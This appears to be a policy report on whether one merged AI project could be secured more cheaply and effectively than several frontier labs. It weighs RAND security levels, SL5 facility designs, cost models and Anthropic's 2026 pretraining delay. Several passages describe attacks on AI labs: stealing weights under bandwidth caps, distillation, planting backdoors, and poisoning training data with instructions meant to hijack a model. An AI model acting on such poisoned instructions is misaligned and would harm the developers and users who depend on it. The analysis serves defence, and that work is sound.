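# Is one AI project easier to secure than many?

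## The question and what there is to protect

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the world's most capable AI systems. These frontier labs compete with one another, and each guards its own work. Some writers on AI policy expect or want the United States, perhaps with its allies, to replace this arrangement with a single project, in which one organisation does all the most advanced development, much as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb. People support or oppose the idea for many reasons, but this report is about security against thieves and saboteurs, especially those who work for foreign states.

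The basic security argument for a single project has two parts. First, the strongest protections, such as fortified sites with no internet connection and staff with government clearances, are expensive, and one project can afford them when several labs paying separately cannot. Second, when several labs have AI of roughly equal capability, a thief can target the least secure one and still get about the same thing.

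How much either half is worth depends on what the attacker is after.

### Weights, insights and integrity

A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) explains why a thief would target this file first. Producing the weights takes chips, data and expertise, and the paper cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only computers, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words or so, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

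Weight files run to terabytes. RAND counts this in the defender's favour, since a large transfer is easier to notice or block, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that anyone with unthrottled access can copy such a file trivially. Transferring one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months if hardware limits the line to one megabit per second. Size therefore protects the weights only where the defender has limited outgoing bandwidth. This is feasible because few people need to read the whole file. Most staff can work through an interface that gives them the model's answers without exposing the weights.

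A rival can use distillation to learn from a stronger model without obtaining its weights. The rival trains its own model on the stronger model's answers, which requires only a customer's access. A single project that sold access to its models would face this risk, just as several labs do.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind a model, such as a better network design or a recipe for training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the report on weights, expresses their value in computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Yet an insight can be small enough to leak in conversation. Participants in the report's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer,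 the design underlying modern language models, could escape in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent that. Researchers also have to know the methods to work with them, so the insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a defender can't keep them all in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also saw little correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

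Stolen weights and stolen insights are useful to different thieves. Weights let a thief use one model immediately, while an insight can improve every model the thief builds from then on. The insight is only useful for this if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build models. A criminal gang could do a lot with the weights but could do little with a training recipe except sell it.

An attacker may also want to sabotage a project rather than steal from it. Defenders then need to protect integrity, the assurance that nobody has tampered with the training data, the training process or the finished model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on defences against leading states, argued that this threat grows as rivals draw level. A country that has caught up has less to gain from stealing and more to gain from slowing its competitor down, and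 covert sabotage could waste a project's time and computing power long before anyone noticed. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* goes further and holds that sabotage alone is enough to cause a catastrophe.

The number of labs also affects sabotage differently from theft. A thief has to succeed at only one lab, while a saboteur who wants to halt a whole country's progress has to succeed at all of them, or only once if there is a single project. A saboteur with a narrower aim, such as putting a hidden backdoor in one widely used model, also needs to succeed at only one lab. The argument about the least secure lab therefore applies mainly to theft, and most strongly to theft of weights.

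### RAND's five levels

Most people in the debate measure defence on a scale that Nevo and colleagues published in 2024. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the class of attacker each should stop. OC3 includes insiders, who have legitimate access and leak, steal or sabotage, willingly or under pressure.

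| Level | Matching class of attacker | Example of what the level should stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: one person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying the same trick on many targets at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A lone hacker looking for an easy way in | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
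| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A criminal syndicate, or a disgruntled employee | An interface that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | OC4: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data |
| SL5 | OC5: 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades | One of the few operations that a leading state puts first | An air gap (no connection to outside networks) around stored weights |

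RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. The security level a lab needs therefore depends partly on how highly some government prioritizes it as a target. Nevo told AI Frontiers that a national AI project would need SL5 only if keeping out an adversary's top-priority operations mattered enough.

RAND words its security levels cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop most or all of the matching attacks. RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim this for SL5, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach that level. The 32 experts it interviewed mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation.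 Both views are a problem for the argument that began this section. If SL3 is enough, several labs may each be able to afford all the protection they need. If no system can do much to stop such an operation, a single project could still lose its weights to the strongest states, however much it spent. The security case for merging therefore requires adequate protection to be possible but too expensive to buy several times over.

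The scale also dates from 2024 and measures an attack in human labour, part of which AI now does. In May 2025 Thiergart, who put most frontier labs between SL2 and SL3, pointed out that someone had just used an OpenAI model, o3, to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. A budget of $1 million buys an attacker more than it did when RAND drew up the table, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026.

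The levels cover only part of what a lab has to protect. The 2024 scale covers theft of weights, and the 2026 report adds a parallel scale for insights. A lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on one and level 2 on the other. Nevo and colleagues called integrity important but left it out of scope, so an outsider can learn little from a lab's SL number about how well the lab could withstand sabotage.

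### Who has argued what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a locked-down national project in June 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study that drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, credits his essays with bringing an idea long familiar in Silicon Valley to a mainstream audience. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he said the labs treated security as an afterthought and predicted that Chinese intelligence would make them its first priority once it grasped what was at stake. He cited an unnamed security expert's estimate that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that cutting the chance below 10% would take something like a government project. He argued that only a state can vet staff intensively,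 threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres like military bases and draw on the experience of its own spies.

He added that a lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security falls behind labs that don't, even though the country would be better off if all of them accepted it. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. He wrote that security alone was, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary. He called his main claim a forecast rather than a recommendation. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that no voluntary merger had happened by 21 May 2026, though some of the forecast's deadlines run to 2028.

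Nearly everything on Aschenbrenner's list is a reason to want a state's help. Much less of it is a reason to want only one lab. A government that can clear the staff of one organisation can in principle clear the staff of three, and it could impose the same 10 percent slowdown on all of them by law. He also gives an example that sits oddly with the merger. Quantitative trading firms, which compete fiercely and could lose their edge in an hour's conversation, keep their secrets rather well. (He offers them as a model for resisting ordinary industrial espionage, which is a much lower bar than a leading state's full effort.)

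Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, directly addresses the choice between one project and several. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do. In a footnote to the version they posted to an online forum, Hadshar and Davidson define centralising as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. They call the essay a rough research note, and its discussion of security lists points for and against centralising.

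A single project may be easier to secure because it would have fewer security systems that can fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money to spend on protection than any one of several labs, and its closer ties to the government would give it access to the state's best defences.

On the other side, a single project might provoke heavier and earlier attacks. The government could also supply strong security to several labs or require it of them. Companies with so much revenue at stake would have reason to comply, though outsiders may find compliance hard to audit. Research could make strong protection cheaper for everyone. Finally, while some openings for attack increase with the number of organisations, others increase with the number of people and buildings. If three labs employ 1,000 people each and the project that replaces them employs 5,000, a foreign service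 has 2,000 more people it might recruit.

Forethought's paper concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that others would want them more, and it does not claim to know which effect is larger. It finds no reason in principle why a government couldn't protect several projects, though it disclaims expertise on this question. Its tentative view that a merger would do more harm than good rests on other grounds, chiefly the concentration of power.

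### Better defended, or less likely to lose its secrets?

Hadshar and Davidson's ledger mixes two questions that people often confuse. One is whether a single project would be better defended, meaning that a given attack on it would be more likely to fail. The other is whether theft from it would be less likely overall, which also depends on how many attacks come and how strong they are. RAND's feasibility scores for different methods of attack each cover a single operation, and RAND explicitly warns that the overall chance of success rises with many attempts.

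Even if a single project would be better defended than many labs, it might still be more likely to lose its weights, because it might draw more attacks. If each serious attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and there are $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose that an attempt on a multi-lab field, aimed at whichever lab looks weakest, succeeds 5 percent of the time, and an attempt on a single project succeeds 2 percent of the time. With ten attempts in each case, the chance of a successful theft is 18 percent for the single project and 40 percent for the labs. If the single project draws forty attempts and the labs still draw ten, the single project's chance rises to 55 percent. These figures are invented, and real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failure.

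The answer may also depend on the attacker. Better defences stop weaker attackers first, so a criminal syndicate that could steal the weights from an SL2 lab would fail at an SL4 lab, however much it wanted them. China is among the most capable attackers and, according to Forethought, a merger would increase its motive to steal the weights more than any other attacker's. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a single project is more likely to keep the weights from spreading to many actors than to keep them from China.

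## What defence against a leading state requires and which costs do not grow with size

A single project could afford better protection than several labs if much of the cost is one that each lab would have to pay separately. Whether it is depends on what the protection consists of, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes in detail. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft of the standard, version 0.1, covers only what labs must begin years ahead, such as buildings and chips. Most of the controls in existing high-security standards would be needed as well.

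The draft assumes an attacker in RAND's top class, an operation with 1,000 specialists that is a leading state's top priority. The typical defender is a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab gets more and more of its models' value from using them internally, so it can tolerate a degree of isolation that would ruin a company that depends on selling access. Besides the model weights, labs would have to protect their research code and the data going into and out of their models, against sabotage as well as theft.

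### The network and the weight enclaves

The whole research operation runs on a network with no outside connection. The network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, if every site follows the same rules and each line between sites passes through two encryption devices from different makers. Thiergart warned in 2025 that frontier engineers did not want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, and under the draft they would not have to.

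The network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves. Only machines in an enclave may work directly with the weights of the most sensitive models to train them, run them or study their internals. An enclave contains as little software as possible and runs a program only after somebody has tested and cryptographically signed it, so nobody can run improvised code there. Researchers work in the wider network and send requests to the enclave. Code that an AI model writes for an experiment also runs outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges.

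A hardware limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if every other measure has failed and nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a number because it depends on the size of the model. For example, a cap of one megabit per second lets out about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of plain text each second, while a ten-terabyte model would take two and a half years to send. This cap might be enough for a few hundred AI agents writing continuously, but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. A lab can do more within the cap by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and having weaker models carry it out.

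Experts disagree about how well limits on output work. Some of the people RAND (2024) interviewed called them incredibly useful and thought they did little harm to legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network line may directly connect two enclaves. Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that sites could exchange updates by disk once a day, and they list as an open question whether any long-distance line can withstand a leading state. The ban on direct lines would also prevent a single project that took over five labs' data centres from combining them into one enclave, so it would have five enclaves to guard, as the labs did.

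### Buildings, chips and supplies

The buildings follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle highly classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that keeps in sound and radio signals. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, wireless devices are banned, and everyone enters through a vestibule with interlocking doors. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a listener can turn back into data, so the racks that process the weights also need their own shielding, which cuts emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The building rules a lab applies would depend on whether it worries only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage or stolen research ideas.

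The AI chips need protection from the computers that house them. In an ordinary server, a main processor called the host manages the AI chips, and an attacker who takes over the host may be able to read what the chips are working on. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to carry a secret identity from the factory, decrypt data only inside itself, lock the host out of its memory while it computes, and encrypt the results before it lets the host back in. They also want each chip to encrypt its traffic with neighbouring chips, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering.

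Labs would have to inspect hardware before first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, and keep track of their suppliers' suppliers. Training data is a supply risk too, because outside text or code can poison a model or carry instructions meant to hijack it. All such data would wait in a separate staging area until software had screened it and a person had reviewed anything the software flagged. The design would also require staff vetting and forbid anyone from being alone with the equipment. RAND had asked for eight independent layers of security for SL5 because it reasoned that a top attacker would already know how to defeat some of them.

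### What a lab cannot yet buy

Some of this doesn't exist yet. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Thiergart and colleagues take as their example, memory isolation and code checking still depend on the main processor, and vendors' security promises exclude physical attacks. Current chips also don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations in ways that leak data. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip's firmware check the order of tasks. A lab could instead fuse operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks leak nothing. It then wouldn't have to wait for the vendor, but this may make its own engineering harder. Security features take years to develop, and a vendor has to include them before it sends a chip's design to the factory, so a lab that asks late has to wait for another generation of chips.

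Screening of training data is less adequate, because even the best available methods don't stop a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and colleagues still require screening, although they write that countering the threat will take research breakthroughs that may not come.

Builders know how to make shielded rooms, but they need to start early. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts on cyber and hardware security, concludes that security is simpler and cheaper to build in at the outset than to add later, which is sometimes impossible. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo quotes Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, who feared that dozens of sites could become stranded assets because nobody can retrofit them. Many critical components come mostly or only from China,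 and some are on back order for years. Gladstone took no side on whether the United States should start a Manhattan Project for AI, but warned that the weaknesses of existing data centres could doom one that began immediately. If existing projects merged, the new project would inherit the same buildings and their weaknesses.

Labs are much closer to being able to run a finished model securely than to train one securely. In 2025 Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether a lab could run models at all under SL5. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), engineers could build an SL5 facility for finished models today from proven technologies, such as data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. The facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency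 response and pilot projects rather than general use.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices. They listed the steps a data centre performs and cut every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, intermittent service and hardly anyone on site. It is poorly suited to research and training, because researchers constantly change their code and bring in new data. RAND's 2024 conclusion that SL5 was not yet possible is therefore out of date for running a finished model, but not for developing the next one. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by IST, which hosts the group, predicts that on the present path AI will probably automate AI research before the labs reach SL5.

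### Four kinds of cost

Thiergart and colleagues don't price these measures. In deciding whether to merge projects, though, the price of each measure matters less than what makes it rise. A country needs to pay some costs only once, however many labs it has. Others rise with the number of organisations, of sites, or of employees and chips.

| Kind of cost | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Shareable: once for any number of projects | Designing security features into chips; research on detecting malicious data; methods for verifying that code leaks nothing; the standard itself and model building plans; mapping where components come from |
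| Per project | A security team and its leadership; designing the isolated network; adapting the project's own training software to the enclaves and reviewing it; supplier contracts; the programme against insiders; practice attacks |
| Per site | Shielded construction; entry vestibules, guards and alarms; encryption devices on lines to other sites; the hardware cap on each enclave; a staging area for incoming data |
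| Growing with staff or chips | Vetting and monitoring; working time lost to security rules; shielded racks; the price of extra features on each chip; hardware inspections |

Merging by itself saves only the per-project costs. It also keeps labs from paying several times for the same research, but they could avoid that without merging by sharing results. The number of sites depends mostly on how much computing the country does. A single project with as many chips as five labs combined needs about as many halls and as much electricity as they do, though it could close a few half-empty buildings.

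Labs currently do some of the shareable work separately. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concludes that the standards were written for other kinds of system, so labs must either treat a training centre as an ordinary data centre or improvise controls. But labs already share some of the work. Several can buy the same chip with the same security features, and the SL5 draft is a joint product. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for their contributions, though they add that this doesn't imply endorsement.

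Projects can also share the research that IAPS considers underfunded, which includes protecting chips against attackers who read their emissions, securing the hardware supply chain and preventing the removal of weights. For example, a better-shielded chip design is as useful to five customers as to one.

How engineers implement a measure can change which row of the table it belongs in. The SL5 draft adds requirements to an existing US government catalogue of security controls and leaves each organisation to fill in many of the details. FAI recommends the same approach, which is easier for organisations that already use the catalogue but requires every lab to have people who can interpret the rules and fit them to its own systems. Comer and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited upside and prefer to design a special-purpose one from the start. Such a design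 might cost more to develop, but a second lab could copy much of it, which would turn a per-project cost into a shareable one.

A lab would need government cooperation or a contract to get a few of the best components, such as encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for classified use and chips from the Pentagon's trusted suppliers. It would not need to merge with its rivals to get them.

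### The arithmetic of merging

Let $D$ stand for the shareable costs, $F$ for the costs of one project, and $S$ for everything that grows with total size, including the sites. If $n$ projects share what they can, together they pay

$$C = D + nF + S.$$

If every project repeats the shareable work, the total is $nD + nF + S$. In an invented example, $D$ is 10 billion dollars, $F$ is 2 billion and $S$ is 8 billion.

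| Arrangement | Shareable | Per project | Growing with size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Five labs that share | 10 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Five labs that each redo the research | 50 | 10 | 8 | 68 |

Merging the labs saves 48 billion between the first row and the last, but they could save 40 billion of that by sharing the research and staying separate. In general, merging $n$ labs that share nothing saves $(n-1)(D+F)$, and sharing alone would save $(n-1)D$. Whatever the number of labs, sharing therefore accounts for $D/(D+F)$ of the saving, which is five-sixths in this example.

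The result depends on $D$ being bigger than $F$. If we swap their values, so that $D$ is 2 and $F$ is 10, one project still pays 20 and five labs that redo everything still pay 68, but five labs that share pay 60, so most of the saving requires a merger. The result also depends on $S$. If $D$ and $F$ keep their original values but $S$ is 80, one project pays 92 and five sharing labs pay 100. A 9 percent difference seems unlikely to decide how well anyone can guard their weights.

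None of these authors estimates $F$, and the training software is probably the biggest source of uncertainty in it. A leading lab's code can run to billions of lines, and Thiergart listed radically simpler training software among SL5's unsolved problems. $F$ could be as large as $D$ if every lab has to strip down and rebuild its own software, but the labs can share most of that work if someone develops a common core they can all use.

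Each project also needs scarce people, which is hard to measure in dollars. RAND wants lab security teams at SL4 and above to have direct experience with state attackers. Few people have that experience, a larger budget doesn't quickly produce more of them, and five labs need five such teams. Nevo's 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the government's own hackers and spies carry out practice attacks on important AI systems every quarter. That would mean four exercises a year for one project and twenty for five labs, all from the same few agencies. This scarcity seems a better argument for merging than the price of buildings or research.

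A merger might also make it easier to get chips with the necessary security features. FAI points out that only a few companies make the key hardware, which leaves buyers with little leverage. A project that placed all of the country's frontier orders could press harder for these features than any one lab. Separate labs could gain much of the same leverage if they agreed on a common specification, but neither arrangement would make chips quicker to design.

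### The estimate of tens of billions

In an essay, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them, and finally full-scale SL5 facilities, which would take "tens of billions in funding".

Nevo's figure of tens of billions covers entire facilities, so it doesn't show that only one project could afford SL5. Nevo doesn't say how much of it is for security and how much is for things any large AI data centre needs. IAPS reports that American data-centre operators were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, so companies might spend a large part of Nevo's tens of billions with or without SL5. In the formula, most of the money belongs in $S$ because it pays for sites and equipment, and $S$ is the same for one project as for five labs of the same total size.

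The estimate would support a merger if a secure facility had to be very large to be worth building. If the smallest one worth building cost $20 billion and a lab could fill only half of it, the lab would be paying for space it didn't need. Merging with another lab would remove the waste, but so would having both labs rent space in the same building. A lab that can fill a facility by itself doesn't have this problem.

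Nevo's plan doesn't depend on a merger either. The government would own the facilities and run them through partnerships like those used for the Department of Energy's national laboratories, in coordination with the frontier labs. Nevo judged in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operations, and that nobody was likely to build one without government support.

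### Whether a larger project has more to guard

A project's size affects how many ways it can be attacked as well as what it pays for defence. Forethought warns that a larger merged project would offer attackers more openings through its people and buildings, but this compares a large effort with a small one. If the total number of people, buildings and chips stays the same, a merger adds no openings of that sort, and the defenders have one set of software to check instead of several slightly different ones.

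A rough formula shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that each separate set of software adds $k$ units of exposure and each employee adds $c$. A single project with $N_1$ employees then has less exposure than $n$ labs with $N_n$ employees between them if

$$c(N_1 - N_n) < (n-1)k.$$

With equal headcounts, the left side is zero and the single project is always less exposed. It becomes more exposed only if the extra people it hires add more exposure than it removed by cutting software. A government that merged the labs to beat China might well hire that many people. But the added exposure would then come from the expansion, which the same government could also have carried out across five separate labs.

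Forethought's point about headcount is much stronger for insights than for weights, a difference that is also lost when people and software are added together. Under the SL5 design, most researchers work outside the enclaves, where they can use a model but cannot copy it. Another thousand of them would mean another thousand people who could leak ideas from memory, but it would barely change the chance of someone copying the weights.

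Extra buildings are a bigger threat to the weights, because each new enclave that runs a model needs its own copy. RAND warns that one less secure copy can undo thorough protection elsewhere. Several copies also weaken the cap on outgoing data. In the earlier illustration, a ten-terabyte model took two and a half years to leak from one enclave, but a thief who controlled five enclaves holding the same model could take a fifth of it from each and finish in six months. A single project that ran its best model at every site it had inherited would be more exposed to this kind of theft than five labs that each ran their own model at one site.

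The argument about software has limits too. Labs already rely on many of the same chips, operating systems and programming libraries, and one thorough audit of these could serve every lab. Merging only reduces the work of checking software that each lab has written for itself, and the enclaves are supposed to contain as little of that as possible. A merged project would also start with five sets of software, plus whatever its engineers built to connect them, until it retired four. Thiergart's advice for reaching SL5 was to reduce complexity radically, because every added component is something else to attack. A small lab that followed this advice could have less to check than a merged project in which every team had kept its old tools.

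## Whether competing labs can pay in money and in time

The argument that one project can afford protection that several labs cannot dates from about 2024, when the labs were much smaller businesses. Judging by Anthropic's 2026 accounts, the money now looks easier to find. Time may be harder to spare, because strong security slows a lab's work while its rivals keep working at full speed.

### The bill and Anthropic's accounts

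Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, which gives a rough idea of what a lab would have to spend. Suppose a lab spends $30 billion on such facilities over five years, or $6 billion a year, plus $2 billion a year on per-project costs, such as its security team and the rebuilding of its training software. Both figures are only illustrations, and the $6 billion probably overstates the cost of security, because the facilities also provide ordinary computing.

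Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, so it must have been roughly $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. For comparison, the table includes a hypothetical lab with revenue of $10 billion a quarter.

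| Lab and period | Revenue at a yearly rate | Facilities at $6 billion a year | Per-project costs at $2 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 9% of revenue | 3% of revenue |
| Invented lab with $10 billion a quarter | $40 billion | 15% | 5% |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2025 | about $3.4 billion | about 180% | about 60% |

Anthropic could now pay both bills with about an eighth of its revenue. In 2025, when it was already a frontier lab, paying them would have taken more than twice its revenue.

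Anthropic has no profits to spend, though. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter, and the Associated Press reported that profit was still elusive for its rivals too. For now, investors would have to pay for any extra security. Anthropic has plenty of their money. (Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge.) *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's October securities filing, put its funds on hand at $131 billion, and the share sale in November raised another $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

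Anthropic has also committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. The $30 billion for secure facilities would be about 3 percent of the total. But Anthropic has already promised that money to suppliers, presumably mostly for ordinary data centres, and converting a finished data centre to SL5 is expensive. A large lab can therefore raise sums on this scale, but it has to order the security before construction starts.

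A smaller lab can spend less on facilities, since it uses fewer chips and could rent part of someone else's secure building. Its per-project costs don't shrink in the same way, because checking a set of training software takes about as much work for 500 employees as for 5,000. A lab with the revenue Anthropic had in 2025 would have to persuade investors to pay for this security, get help from a government, or go without it. Few labs that small can now buy enough computing to stay at the frontier, so most labs with the most valuable weights can pay. Paying is harder for a lab slightly behind the leaders, whose models are still worth stealing but whose budget is a fraction of theirs.

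### How security slows the work

Nevo acknowledges a trade-off between speed and security but doesn't estimate how large it is. That depends on how often the controls interrupt people.

An air gap cuts researchers off from the web, online code libraries and other companies' AI services. Somebody has to bring each update or dataset in through a staging area and screen it before anyone can use it. A researcher who would normally download missing software in a minute might wait a day.

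Code signing slows machine-learning research, in which people repeatedly change a few lines, run the program and look at the result. In an enclave that runs only signed code, each change needs a test, a review and a signature first. If a cycle normally takes 20 minutes and the review adds 40, a researcher gets a third as many attempts in a day. Under a two-person rule, nobody may touch the equipment alone, so each repair takes twice the labour, and a machine that fails at night may hold up a training run until a second engineer arrives.

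The cap on an enclave's outgoing data also prevents a lab from serving its best model to the public from inside the enclave. The lab can keep the model inside and lose the sales, or it can put copies on servers with weaker protection and sell access from there.

Let $f$ be the share of a lab's work that goes through these controls, and $m$ the factor by which they lengthen it. Work that would have taken one month then takes

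$$1 + f(m-1)$$

months. If a fifth of the work goes through the controls and takes half as long again, the lab needs 10 percent more time for everything. If three-fifths of it does, the lab needs 30 percent more. The SL5 draft keeps $f$ down by leaving most researchers outside the enclaves, though they still work behind the air gap.

Even a 10 percent increase in development time matters when labs are close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab with a three-month lead needs 10 percent more time than its rivals for the same work, it loses the lead after the rivals have worked for 30 months. If it needs 30 percent more time, it loses the lead after they have worked for ten months.

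The real loss could be faster, because labs increasingly use their own models to do research, so a lab with weaker models improves them more slowly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 people at frontier labs wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, partly to have time to develop security measures, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make that possible.

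### Nevo's two market failures

Nevo gives two reasons why AI companies will spend less on security than would be best for society, even though they want to protect their secrets.

One is that a lab bears only part of the harm from a successful attack. Nevo's example is a foreign adversary that plants hidden backdoors in a model for use in a war. As long as there is peace, the company's profits don't suffer. Or suppose that a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and that some measure would cut the chance of it by ten percentage points. The measure is worth $1 billion to the lab and $10 billion to society. If it costs $3 billion, a lab that thinks only of its own accounts won't buy it. (It has even less reason to if the thief can get an equivalent model from a rival.)

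The other problem is competition, which Aschenbrenner described with his 10 percent slowdown. A lab puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security while other market leaders don't.

In 2025, Nevo cited the labs' public promises as evidence. For models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass deaths, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These promises fit the theory, though they are old by the field's standards and a lab may do more than it promises.

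A merger would fix only part of the problem that a lab doesn't bear all the harm from a breach of its security. When someone steals from one American lab, the others also lose some of their advantage over foreign competitors. A merged company would bear that loss too, but it still wouldn't pay for the damage a backdoor did in a war. A state that owned the project would have reason to care about that damage, but a state could also make separate companies liable for it or pay for their protection. A merger would also keep labs from falling behind their rivals when they take time for security, at least among domestic labs. A rule that imposed the same security on all of them would do this too, if the government could enforce it.

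### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 one lab did slow down first, to a limited extent. Amodei announced on the 30th that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

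Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic kept selling its existing models and doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in previous months. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company also repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems and built computing clusters with very limited access to make its models harder to steal.

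Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model during testing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays". These measures are evidence that a lab will give up some sales for safety, but they have little to do with theft.

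The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the training delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (its median estimate). Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. A lab that keeps doing research during the delay can start the postponed run with better methods, which probably explains most of the difference between six weeks and three days.

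Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving future models. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the effect is modest because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse.

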